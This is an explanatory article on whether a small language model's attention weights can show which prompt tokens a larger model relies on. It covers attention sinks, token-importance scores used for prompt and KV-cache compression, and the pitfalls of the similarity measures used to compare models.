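# Whether attention patterns in small models explain which tokens large models use

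## What are attention weights, and what would it mean for a small model's to explain a large one?

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Most current ones are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Inside a transformer, information moves from earlier places in the text to later ones. Attention weights are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much a given place takes from each earlier one. They are easy to read off and look like a record of what the model used, so people have been tempted to treat them as explanations. A more recent idea is to run a small model on a text, which takes little computation, and use its attention weights to infer which parts of the text a much larger model will use.

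A transformer works on tokens, pieces of text that can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In Meta's Llama 3 models, a token covers about 3.94 characters of English on average, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Both add their result to the existing vector at each position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

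The attention part consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned parameters and attention weights. Vaswani and colleagues used eight per layer. They argued that a single head blurs distinctions by averaging over everything it draws on, whereas several heads can each pick out something different.

### One head, three tokens

For every token, a head multiplies the token's current vector by three learned matrices and so gets a query, a key and a value vector. Queries and keys determine the weights, and the value vectors carry the content. The whole operation fits in one line:

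softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V stack the query, key and value vectors of all tokens, one row per token, and d is the number of entries in a key. QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key. The dot products are divided by √d because they tend to be large for long vectors (for independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d), and training barely makes progress when the inputs to the softmax are large. The softmax takes the exponential of each scaled entry and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in its row. The results are the attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1 in each row. A model that writes text also applies a mask, which sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity so that their weights become 0.

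In this example, a head with d = 4 processes the text "The cat sat", and the query at "sat" is (1, 1, 1, 1). The numbers are invented, and the value vectors have only two entries to keep the sum readable.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0.1, 0) | (0.07, 0) |
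| cat | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (2, 1) | (0.49, 0.24) |
| sat | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.09) |

The last column adds up to (0.56, 0.33), which is the head's output at "sat". The layer multiplies this by one more matrix and adds the result to what the other heads produce.

A token with a large attention weight can still contribute little to the result. In the example, "the" has two thirds of the weight, but its value vector is so short that "cat" adds about eight times as much. This is hard to reconcile with the natural reading of attention weights. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) states that reading when it describes each weight as "a direct indication of how important each feature vector is". Later steps can widen the gap between a token's weight and its influence. *Attention Meets Post-hoc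 Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) works through a one-layer model and points out that if the final matrix maps a token's value vector to zero, that token's attention weight has no influence, whatever its size.

### The attention sink

Real models normally put large attention weights on some tokens that contribute little. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) coined the term "attention sink" for a token, usually the first, that receives large weights regardless of the text. They attribute sinks to the softmax, which makes the weights at each position sum to 1. Even when no token is relevant to a head, that weight must go somewhere, and the first token is available to every later position.

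In one of their tests, Llama-2-13B kept only the most recent 1,024 tokens in memory while it processed a book, and its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) was 5,158. When it kept the book's first four tokens and the 1,020 most recent ones, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60. So the model breaks down without tokens at the start to act as sinks, but it hardly matters which tokens they are. The phrase "the tokens a model needs" is therefore ambiguous, because a model can need some token in a position without needing that particular one.

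*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines one head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head gives it a large weight. Otherwise the weight goes to the first token, the sink. Its value vector is the shortest of all, so the head adds almost nothing. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, defines a sink by this mismatch between weight and contribution, not by high weight alone.

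Sinks also distort comparisons between models. Two models that both put most of their weight on the first token will look nearly identical even if they distribute the rest very differently. *SmallKV* (2025) leaves the first few tokens out when it compares attention in small and large models, because including them can raise the similarity to as much as 0.99.

### Small and large models of one family

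Developers usually release a model as a family of several sizes with the same basic design and similar training data. The Llama 3.1 family has models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

| | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 80 | 126 |
| Heads per layer | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Heads in total | 1,024 | 5,120 | 16,128 |
| Width (numbers in each token's vector) | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
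| Heads that give the first token an average weight of at least 0.8 | 46% | 73% | 78% |

The last row comes from Barbero and colleagues, who ran 170 prompts through each model. Sinks get stronger as models get larger. Their explanation is that sinks keep a model's layers from mixing all tokens into a single average, a problem that would otherwise grow with depth.

It is hard to compare the 8B and 70B models head by head to see whether they attend to the same tokens, because they have different numbers of heads and there is no natural way to pair them. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so reordering them doesn't change the result, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows. A head's number therefore doesn't identify its counterpart in another model. Even the number of heads is somewhat arbitrary. *Generalized Linear Mode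 Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) notes that one head can be split into two with the same attention weights, the first supplying a fraction α of the original output and the second the remaining 1 − α. Models from different families are even harder to compare, because their tokenizers split the same text into different tokens and, as *IAM* (2025) observes, their tables of attention weights then differ in size.

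Researchers compare attention weights across models in two ways. Some match each head with its most similar counterpart, while others reduce all the weights to one number per token. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) take the second approach for 67 models, reasoning that heads of different models have no correspondence.

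### From thousands of weights to one score

That single number is a token importance score, and the demand for it comes mostly from engineering. During prefill, a model processes the whole prompt and computes key and value vectors for every token in every layer. During decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time, and it stores these vectors in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at each step. Llama 3 405B stores about 258,000 numbers per token, even though groups of its heads share key and value vectors to save space. A prompt of 100,000 tokens therefore requires about 26 billion numbers. If engineers can tell which tokens are unimportant, they can leave them out of the prompt to save prefill work or delete their entries from the cache to save memory.

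The simplest score adds up the weights that a token receives from all positions. Suppose that in the three-token example "cat" gives 0.73 to "The" and 0.27 to itself. "The" comes first, so it can give weight only to itself. The sums are then 2.40 for "The", 0.51 for "cat" and 0.09 for "sat". Some of this difference results from token order, since three positions can attend to "The" but only one can attend to "sat".

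The next step is to combine the heads, usually by taking the mean or the maximum of their weights. Lopardo and colleagues warn that the two can lead to very different explanations. If a second head at "sat" gave weights of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30, the means over both heads would be 0.58, 0.22 and 0.20, and "cat" would come second. The maxima would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.30, which would put "sat" second. The mean favours tokens that get a little weight from many heads, while the maximum favours a token that gets a lot of weight from one head, at the risk of promoting noise from a head that does nothing useful.

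*Speculative Prefill* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2025) uses Llama 3.1 8B as the draft model, the small model that guesses on behalf of the large one, and the 70B or 405B version as the target model. The draft model reads the prompt and writes up to eight tokens. With eight written tokens, each prompt token has 8 × 32 × 32 = 8,192 attention weights, one for every combination of written token, layer and head. The method takes the maximum over layers and heads, then the mean over the written tokens. Writing ahead is meant to reduce bias towards tokens at the start and end of the prompt. *Cross-Family Speculative Prefill* (2026) uses the same method. *Draft-based Approximate Inference for LLMs* (2025) instead gives more weight to positions near the end, then takes the maximum over layers, heads and positions.

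Maiorca and colleagues multiply each weight by the length of the vector the head writes from that token, then average over positions and sum over heads. In the example above, the multiplication would move "cat" ahead of "The" at the position of "sat". There is no standard method for combining attention weights, so which tokens a model "attends to" always depends on the method chosen.

### Why use a small model as a stand-in

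Some large models are closed. OpenAI and Google, for example, sell access to GPT-4o and Gemini but keep the internals private, so outsiders can't see the attention weights. They can only change the input and see how the output changes, which gets expensive. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for LIME, a common method of this kind that deletes words at random and fits a simple formula to the changes in the output. One explanation takes around 1,000 queries, so 50 examples take around 50,000, which cost more than $100 on GPT-4o. At the prices the paper lists, a million input tokens cost $2.50 on GPT-4o and $0.18 on Llama 3.1 8B, which also runs on one consumer graphics card.

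With open models, the main motive is to save compute. An 8B draft model has about a fiftieth of the parameters of the 405B model, so having it read the prompt first takes little compute compared with what is saved if the large model can then skip most of the tokens.

### Three claims that can come apart

"A small model's attention explains which tokens a large model uses" bundles together three claims:

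1. The similarity claim: the two models give similar attention weights to the same text. *IAM* calls this, for models of one series, a fundamental premise of its method.
2. The faithfulness claim: a model's attention weights show what its output depended on. Brauwers and Frasincar state it as intuition, and researchers have disputed it since 2019.
3. The transfer claim: the tokens that the small model ranks high are the ones the large model needs. *Draft-based Approximate Inference for LLMs* relies on it when it drops low-scoring tokens from the target model's prompt.

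If similarity and faithfulness both held exactly, transfer would more or less follow. It might not follow completely, because a model can use a token without needing it. If a prompt mentions the meeting place twice, for example, the model may use one mention but could do without it. Similarity can also hold without faithfulness. If two models both put their attention weight on the same sink, their patterns match perfectly, but the match doesn't help explain either model's answer.

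Transfer can also hold when both of the other claims fail. Suppose a prompt reads "Lunch is at noon. The meeting is in Lyon. Bring a coat. Where is the meeting?" The small model gives a weight of 0.5 to the full stop after "Lyon" and 0.05 to "Lyon" itself, because an earlier layer has already copied the content of the sentence to its last token. The large model does the opposite, so the weights are not similar. The small model's weights are also not faithful to its input, because deleting the full stop leaves its answer unchanged, while deleting "Lyon" makes it wrong. But selection methods often keep whole stretches of neighbouring tokens, and here the stretch around the full stop is the sentence about the meeting, so the large model receives that sentence and answers correctly.

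That is enough if the goal is to save computing time, but it doesn't show how the large model reached its answer, because the small model's weights pointed to a punctuation mark that neither answer depended on.

There are real cases in which a small model's ranking carries over with no help from attention weights. Liu, Yu and colleagues ran LIME and a related method on small open models and used the results to explain larger ones. These borrowed explanations reached over 90% of the fidelity of explanations made with the large model itself, at about 11% of the cost, and they guided the removal of examples from GPT-4o prompts without loss of performance. (The 90% owes something to selection. They admit a small model only for tasks on which it passes a statistical test at that very threshold, and only for inputs on which both models give the same answer.)

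Maiorca and colleagues also tested Mamba and RWKV-4, language models that have no attention mechanism. They measured how strongly each model's output responds to a slight change in each token's vector. The resulting sensitivity profiles matched the transformers' attention-based profile about as well as a transformer's own sensitivity profile does.

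## How is agreement between two models' attention measured?

Papers usually summarize the agreement between two models' attention as a single number, using one of at least eight common formulas. For the same attention weights, some formulas can give a near-perfect score while others give the worst possible score.

Suppose a small and a large model read the same six tokens, and one head in each has these attention weights at the last position (the numbers are invented):

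| Token | 1 (sink) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Large model | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

Both heads put 70% of their weight on the sink. The large model's head ranks the other five tokens in exactly the reverse order of the small model's. A measure of whether the small model finds the tokens that the large model uses should give a low score here.

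### Comparing the weights themselves

Let xᵢ and yᵢ be the weights that the two heads give to token i. Their cosine similarity is

Σxᵢyᵢ / (√Σxᵢ² · √Σyᵢ²)

Cosine similarity is 1 if the two heads' weights are proportional and 0 if no token gets weight from both heads. Because the formula multiplies the weights, the largest ones dominate. In the example, the sink adds 0.49 to the numerator and the other five tokens together add 0.0112, so the cosine is 0.97. Without the sink, it is 0.39. Attention weights are never negative, so the cosine can't drop below 0, even when the two heads rank the tokens in opposite order.

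Pearson correlation is cosine similarity computed after subtracting each model's mean weight, and it runs from -1 to 1. In this example, it is 0.95 with the sink and -0.62 without it. Pearson correlation ignores how concentrated the weights are. A nearly flat head with weights (0.28, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24) and a focused one with weights (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) have a Pearson correlation of 1 but a cosine similarity of 0.57.

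That may be why Pearson correlation did so badly in a test in *IAM*. The researchers replaced the attention weights of each head in the latter half of the layers of Alibaba's Qwen2-72B with those of the most similar head in Qwen2-0.5B. Log perplexity rose from 2.14 in the unmodified model to 2.58 when they picked the most similar head by cosine similarity, 2.59 when they used the sum of absolute differences, and 4.98 when they used Pearson correlation.

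Jensen-Shannon divergence treats each head's weights as a probability distribution and measures how far both are from their average, mᵢ = (xᵢ + yᵢ)/2:

½ Σxᵢ log₂(xᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σyᵢ log₂(yᵢ/mᵢ)

The divergence is 0 if the two heads' weights are identical and 1 if the heads attend to no token in common. *DeferKV* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) subtracts it from 1 so that a higher score means more similar attention. The heads in the example score 0.91 with the sink, and 0.70 when the sink is removed and the remaining weights are scaled up to sum to 1. The sink adds nothing to the divergence because both heads give it the same weight, 70%, so they can differ only in how they distribute the other 30%.

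*Leveraging redundancy in attention with Reuse Transformers* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler related measure, 1 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between the two heads' attention weights. This is the share of the weight that the two heads place identically. In the example, it is 84% with the sink and 47% without.

### Comparing the top tokens, or the whole order

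An engineer who wants to shorten a prompt only needs to know which tokens to keep, and can ignore the exact weights. Top-k overlap compares the two sets directly. If A and B are the k highest-scored tokens of each model, the overlap o and the Jaccard similarity J are

o = |A ∩ B| / k  and  J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two sets of k tokens have overlap o, they share o·k tokens and together contain 2k − o·k different ones. Their Jaccard similarity is therefore J = o/(2 − o), and conversely o = 2J/(1 + J). An overlap of 0.63 in one paper is the same result as a Jaccard similarity of 0.46 in another.

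Both measures ignore the order of tokens within the top k. They also count a near miss as a mismatch, such as when one model's top k includes "Lyon" and the other's includes the full stop right after it instead.

*SnapKV* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for shrinking the KV cache, uses a related measure called the hit rate. A token counts as important if its weight during generation exceeds a threshold, and the hit rate is the share of important tokens that a selection includes. Selecting more tokens can raise the hit rate but never lower it, so a hit rate means little without the keep rate.

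Rank correlations use the complete order. With dᵢ for the difference between token i's two ranks and n for the number of tokens, Spearman's rho is

1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's tau takes the number of token pairs that both models put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Both correlations are -1 for the five ordinary tokens in the example.

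Rank correlations give every rank the same importance. *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) criticizes Kendall's tau for this in a different field. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, 98% of token pairs have both tokens outside the top 100. Two models could therefore agree perfectly on the 100 most important tokens and still get a tau near 0 because they order the rest differently.

Rank-biased overlap is a compromise, which Webber and colleagues proposed in 2010, according to *An Order-Sensitive Conflict Measure for Random Permutation Sets* (2025). It computes the top-k overlap at every depth (top 1, top 2, top 3 and so on) and takes a weighted average in which the deeper lists count less:

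(1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) · A_d

A_d is the overlap of the two top-d lists. The parameter p lies between 0 and 1, and *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024) explains that a small p puts most of the weight at the top of the lists. With p = 0.9, the first ten depths carry 65% of the weight. For long prompts, p must be very close to 1, or the score will depend on a handful of tokens.

Here is the example under all eight measures. (For rank-biased overlap, p is 0.5, and the agreement counts as 1 beyond the end of the lists.)

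| Measure | All six tokens | Without the sink | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0 to 1 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.95 | -0.62 | -1 to 1 |
| 1 − Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0 to 1 |
| Top-2 overlap | 0.50 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Jaccard similarity of the top 2 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0 to 1 |
| Spearman's rho | -0.14 | -1 | -1 to 1 |
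| Kendall's tau | -0.33 | -1 | -1 to 1 |

### What would two unrelated models score?

The top-k overlap expected by chance depends on k. Two unrelated rankings of the same tokens share on average 10% of the tokens in their top 10%, which is a Jaccard similarity of about 0.05, and 50% of the tokens in their top half. For Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations, the chance level is 0.

Cosine similarity is easier to misread, because its chance level depends on how the weights are distributed. Two unrelated sets of weights that both follow an exponential distribution have a cosine of about 0.5. If both heads spread their weight almost evenly, the cosine is close to 1 regardless of the text.

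These baselines still assume that unrelated models rank tokens at random, but real models all tend to rank sinks and recent tokens highly. A better baseline keeps these shared tendencies and removes only the link to the text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, do this for comparisons of models' internal vectors. They repeatedly shuffle how the two models' inputs are paired, recompute the similarity each time, and take a high percentile of the results as the new zero point. They score anything below it as 0 and rescale the rest so that perfect similarity remains 1.

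The equivalent for attention would be to compare the small model's attention weights on one text with the large model's attention weights on another text of the same length. Any remaining similarity is unrelated to the texts' content.

The correction can change the conclusion. Before correction, Gröger and colleagues' data seemed to confirm that models converge as they grow. After correction, most of that trend disappeared for measures of overall similarity, but measures of which items are close neighbours still showed significant agreement.

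### How well does a model agree with itself?

Even a perfect stand-in wouldn't necessarily score 1, because a model's own attention changes as it writes. Li and colleagues measured this on chat prompts of over 3,000 tokens. They cut the end of each prompt into windows of 128 tokens, noted which prompt tokens got high average weights from each window, and compared these with the tokens that the model attended to while answering. The tokens that got high weights from the last window were largely the same as those the model attended to across four successive windows of 128 generated tokens. But the important tokens changed when they asked different questions about the same document, so a document has no fixed set of important tokens for a small model to find.

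In *EchoKV*, Zou and Yuan (2026) had Mistral-7B write eight tokens ahead with most of its cache removed, and used the resulting queries to pick 128 prompt tokens per layer. They compared these with the 128 tokens picked using the model's real queries when it had its full cache. The overlap fell from 0.92 at the first written token to 0.77 at the eighth, though they tested only 20 samples.

They also tried a guess that needs less compute, moving the query of the last prompt token to the positions of the coming answer. Its overlap with the real query at the third answer token was 0.93 in the first layer, 0.60 in the middle of the model and 0.43 in the last layer. These figures compare queries from the same model, only three tokens apart, so an overlap of 0.43 between a small and a large model is not necessarily poor.

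Some of the gap seems to close as soon as the answer begins. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues compared attention at single positions with the average attention from the ninth answer token on. Moving from the last prompt token to the first answer token raised the overlap of the top 512 by 0.052. Each further answer token added only 0.007 on average.

A model's agreement with itself is a useful yardstick, but it isn't a strict upper limit. A small model that first drafts an answer could predict the large model's later attention better than the large model's own reading of the prompt does. (A more demanding yardstick lets the large model rank the tokens with its own answer in view.)

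### Sinks and nearby tokens

Whether to exclude attention sinks depends on the purpose of the comparison. They belong in a test of whether one model's attention weights can replace another's inside the network, because the replacement has to reproduce them. When the goal is to find which words of the prompt matter, sinks only hide disagreement between the models. Removing the first few tokens may not be enough to exclude them, since sinks can also appear later in a text.

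Recent tokens cause a milder version of the same problem. *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces several common patterns, including sinks and heads that always attend a fixed distance back, to queries that barely change from one position to the next and to the way models encode position. Any two models with these features will agree to some extent regardless of the text's content. But the attention of heads that retrieve information from far back shifts with little regularity, so agreement between two models' retrieval heads is much better evidence that they search for the same content.

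Wang and colleagues therefore leave out the last 32 prompt tokens and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. Scores that add up weights over all positions have the opposite bias, towards early tokens. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *G-KV* that such sums easily give too little weight to the end of a long text. Two models scored this way will both have high scores for early tokens, partly because of how the scores are calculated.

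### The size of k

A larger k raises the overlap o by chance alone. The rescaled score (o − c)/(1 − c), where c is the overlap expected by chance, corrects for this. An overlap of 0.63 becomes 0.59 if each model keeps its top 10%, but only 0.26 if each keeps its top half.

Overlap between selections of tokens can mislead if it isn't compared with chance, as a result from Liao and colleagues shows. They split the last 512 tokens of a model's output into four windows and recorded which earlier tokens each window attended to most. The windows' choices agreed less as the number of retained tokens fell. But when each window retained 55% of the tokens, the combined choices of the first three windows contained almost 95% of the last window's choices. Three unrelated selections of that size would together cover 1 − 0.45³, or about 91%, of all tokens, and so would contain about 91% of the last window's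 choices by chance.

Measuring agreement at a single k is not enough. A curve showing agreement for k from about 1% to 50% of the prompt, plotted with the agreement expected by chance, would be far more informative.

### Averaging before or after comparing

Suppose each model has two attention heads and the text has two tokens. The small model's heads have weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), while both of the large model's heads have (0.5, 0.5). Averaging over heads gives (0.5, 0.5) for both models, although no head in one resembles any head in the other.

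*Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Large Language Models* (Mu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows how much averaging heads can change the measured agreement. The researchers compared layers within each of four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. When they averaged the heads of each layer first, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between layers was mostly around 0.05. When they instead paired individual heads in adjacent layers by number, it was about 0.2. Pairing the heads at random gave much the same result, as one would expect if head numbers are arbitrary.

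Averaging attention over heads before comparing two models is enough if a method ranks tokens by that average, but a method that copies weights from one head to another needs the individual heads to agree.

The same choice arises for positions. *IAM* joins a head's attention weights from every position in the text into one vector and computes a single cosine. This gives early positions a lot of influence, because the first token can only attend to itself, with a weight of 1, while later positions spread their weight over many tokens. For a head that spreads its weight evenly over a text of 100 tokens, the first ten positions account for 56% of the sum of squares in the cosine's denominator. Computing the similarity at each position and then averaging, as Bhojanapalli and colleagues do, avoids this.

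The measured similarity also depends on text length. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared copies of the same small model that differed only in their random starting point, and found that the similarity of their heads fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. *SmallKV* matches heads on 100 to 200 tokens and *IAM* on at most 100. It is doubtful that similarity measured at those lengths carries over to prompts of 100,000 tokens, where selecting tokens would save the most.

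### Picking the best match

A head in one model has no natural counterpart in another, so many researchers search for the closest match. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020) matched each head with the most similar head in another model. When Mu and colleagues paired heads this way, the divergence between layers fell from 0.2 to below 0.1.

Part of that improvement is real, but part comes from searching over many candidates. Suppose the similarities between unrelated heads are independent and roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of 360 candidates will then score about 0.79, even with no relationship between the models. Gröger and colleagues show that this increase grows at most in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The growth is slow, but it always favours larger models because they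 have more layers and heads to choose from. Bali and colleagues saw a small effect of this kind when they allowed a head's partner to come from any layer, not just the same one.

The same small-model head can be matched to many large-model heads. *IAM* matches the 5,120 heads of Qwen2-72B with the 360 it counts in Qwen2-0.5B, and one small-model head is the best match more than 1,200 times. This head may have a generic pattern, such as a strong attention sink, that slightly resembles many others. The average similarity of the matched pairs would then be high even though the small model lacks most of the variety in the large model's attention patterns.

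There are several ways to take the search into account:

- Choose the pairs on some texts and measure the similarity on others. This is the simplest remedy, and the result has an obvious meaning.
- Fix one partner per head. Bhojanapalli and colleagues choose it by the average over 10,000 examples, which leaves less room for lucky matches than choosing anew for every prompt, as *SmallKV* and *IAM* do.
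- Build the search into the chance level. Gröger and colleagues repeat it on shuffled data, so the zero point contains the same bonus as the real score. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) does the same with its maximum over all pairs of layers.

### Aligning different tokenizers

All the formulas above assume both models split the text into the same tokens. Suppose one model splits "unbelievable claim" into "un", "believ", "able" and "claim", with attention weights of 0.10, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.60. The other splits it into "unbeliev", "able" and "claim", with weights of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.55.

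*IAM* aligns such texts by their longest common subsequence, the longest list of tokens that occurs in both in the same order. In this example, the subsequence is "able" and "claim". *IAM* then compares the weights (0.10, 0.60) with (0.15, 0.55), leaving out 30% of each model's weight.

Another option is to add up the weights within each word, which gives (0.40, 0.60) and (0.45, 0.55) and keeps all the weight. Sums favour words that a tokenizer splits into many pieces, but averaging over tokens would give "unbelievable" 0.13 in one model and 0.23 in the other. With either method, top-k overlap compares the top k words instead of the top k tokens.

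Models from different families get lower similarity scores than models from the same family, but token alignment can lower a score as well as differences between the models. One way to separate these effects would be to take two models that share a tokenizer, discard tokens at the same rate, apply the same alignment, and measure how much their score falls.

### A checklist for reading a reported overlap

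1. Which formula is it? Convert Jaccard to overlap, or the reverse, before comparing two papers.
2. What share of the tokens does k represent, and what would chance give at that share?
3. Did the researchers remove sinks and the most recent tokens? If they didn't, treat a high cosine as uninformative about the rest of the text.
4. Did they average over heads before comparing? Then the score supports claims about token rankings, but not about individual heads.
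5. Did they search for the best match, among how many candidates, and did they test the matches on new texts?
6. How long were the texts, and did both models use the same tokenizer?
7. How well does the large model agree with itself under the same measure?

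## Do small and large models have similar attention patterns?

By most measures, small and large models in the same family distribute their attention in much the same way. The small differences still matter, because a large model gets clearly worse when it is made to use the attention weights of a smaller model from its family. The measured agreement between families is far lower, although different tokenizers may account for part of the gap.

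### From BERT to current models

BERT, a Google model from 2018, fills in missing words, and its heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) found that many of these heads follow generic patterns. Some attend to separators, some to the token a fixed distance away, and some spread their attention over the whole sentence. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) adds that the heads carry redundant information and that the same patterns recur across tasks. If attention consists largely of a few stock patterns, a small model could have most of them.

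*IAM* and *SmallKV* both credit *bert2BERT* (2021), which aimed to grow a large model out of a small one, with the finding that small and large BERT models have similar attention patterns. In one example, the researchers expanded a model from four heads per layer to eight. When they copied the old parameters and filled the gaps with random numbers, the new heads had messy patterns and the old patterns broke down. When they also used parameters from the small model's next layer, the large model's first layer had patterns much like those of the small model's second layer. The large model inherited these patterns from the small one, so the example can't show whether two models would develop similar patterns separately.

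*IAM* and *SmallKV* looked at current language models. For *IAM*, the researchers ran Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-72B on Wikipedia text and paired each head of the large model with its most similar head in the small one. The average cosine similarity was 0.954. With Llama 3.2 1B in place of Qwen2-7B, it was only 0.568. (Choosing the best match among hundreds of heads raises both figures.)

That comparison changes both the size and the family of the small model. *SmallKV* helps to separate the two, although it compares one summed score per token for each head instead of the separate weights. It pairs the heads whose top-scoring tokens overlap most and takes the cosine similarity of their scores. For Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2-7B on 200 Wikipedia passages, the similarities averaged 0.947. About 78% were above 0.9, and only 0.02% were below 0.5.

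The researchers then tried other models and texts, and left out the first few tokens so that attention sinks wouldn't inflate the results. BBH contains reasoning tasks, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions.

| Small model | Large model | Text | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | Qwen2-7B | MMLU | 0.98 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Qwen2-7B | GSM8K | 0.85 |
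| Qwen2-0.5B | Qwen2-7B | BBH | 0.85 |
| Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-72B | BBH | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-14B | BBH | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-14B | BBH | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-14B | BBH | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | BBH | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | BBH | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | BBH | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2-7B | BBH | 0.56 |

Llama 3.2 1B has a similarity score of 0.98 with a larger Llama model but only 0.56 with a Qwen model about as large as the larger Llama, so its small size can't explain the low score. Size seems to matter little, since a Qwen2.5 model with 14 times as many parameters as a small one scores only 0.03 higher. The choice of text makes a bigger difference. The same two Qwen2 models score 0.98 on exam questions and 0.85 on the other two sets.

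Agreement also fell as a dialogue went on, from 0.822 in the first turn to 0.782 in the fifth. Five turns are too few to tell whether it would level off.

The gap between families may be partly an artefact. Llama 3 models normally read a special start token before the text, and this token acts as the sink. Qwen2 models have no such token. *IAM* compares only the tokens that both models share, which would remove the start token and, with it, most of the attention weight of many Llama heads. But *SmallKV* leaves out the first tokens and reports almost the same figure, so sinks are unlikely to be the main reason. Differences in how the tokenizers split words could still lower both results. A small model from another family may still be able to pick useful passages from a prompt despite a low cosine similarity, because that takes much coarser agreement.

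### Overwriting the large model's attention

*IAM* also tests this similarity in practice by replacing the large model's attention weights with the small model's. The small model's weights then determine where each head takes information from, but the information itself still comes from the large model's value vectors.

Log perplexity rose from 2.14 to 2.58 when attention weights from Qwen2-0.5B replaced those in the second half of Qwen2-72B, but only to 2.41 with weights from Qwen2-7B. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity rose from 8.5 to 13.2 and 11.2, respectively. So the model still works as a language model, but the two sets of weights are not interchangeable, despite an average cosine similarity of 0.954.

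Benchmark results look better. With 30% of the layers overwritten, performance was almost unchanged. At 50%, it remained fairly high, the KV cache shrank by about 22%, and the first token arrived 12 to 17% sooner. However, the researchers had first trained the small model to supply weights that suit the large one, so these results overstate how well a small model would do without that training.

It matters a great deal which layers the small model takes over. The researchers overwrote eight layers of Qwen2-72B at a time and measured its accuracy on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%:

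| Layers overwritten | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0–8 | 56.7% |
| 8–16 | 54.4% |
| 16–24 | 81.6% |
| 24–32 | 80.2% |
| 32–40 | 81.9% |
| 40–48 | 78.4% |
| 48–56 | 67.8% |
| 56–64 | 74.1% |
| 64–72 | 83.0% |
| 72–80 | 81.5% |

Overwriting either of the first two blocks does by far the most damage. The same is true for summaries of long reports, where the normalized scores for these blocks are 0.16 and 0.26, compared with 0.64 to 1.09 for the other blocks.

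This is surprising because the early layers are among the most similar. In a layer-by-layer comparison of Qwen2-7B with Qwen2-72B, the first half of the large model had the closest matches, apart from the first two layers. Those two layers might explain the damage in the first block, but not in the second, which has the worst result of all even though it lies entirely in the similar region. Overwriting the most similar layers first also worked less well than starting from the end of the model.

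Their explanation is that errors accumulate. A wrong weight in layer 10 alters the vectors that the next 70 layers receive, and those layers compute their own queries and keys from the altered vectors. An error in layer 75 passes through only a few more layers. This is plausible but can't fully explain the results, because overwriting layers 48 to 56 does more damage than overwriting layers 16 to 24, even though fewer layers follow. In Llama 3.1 70B, only the final layers tolerate the replacement.

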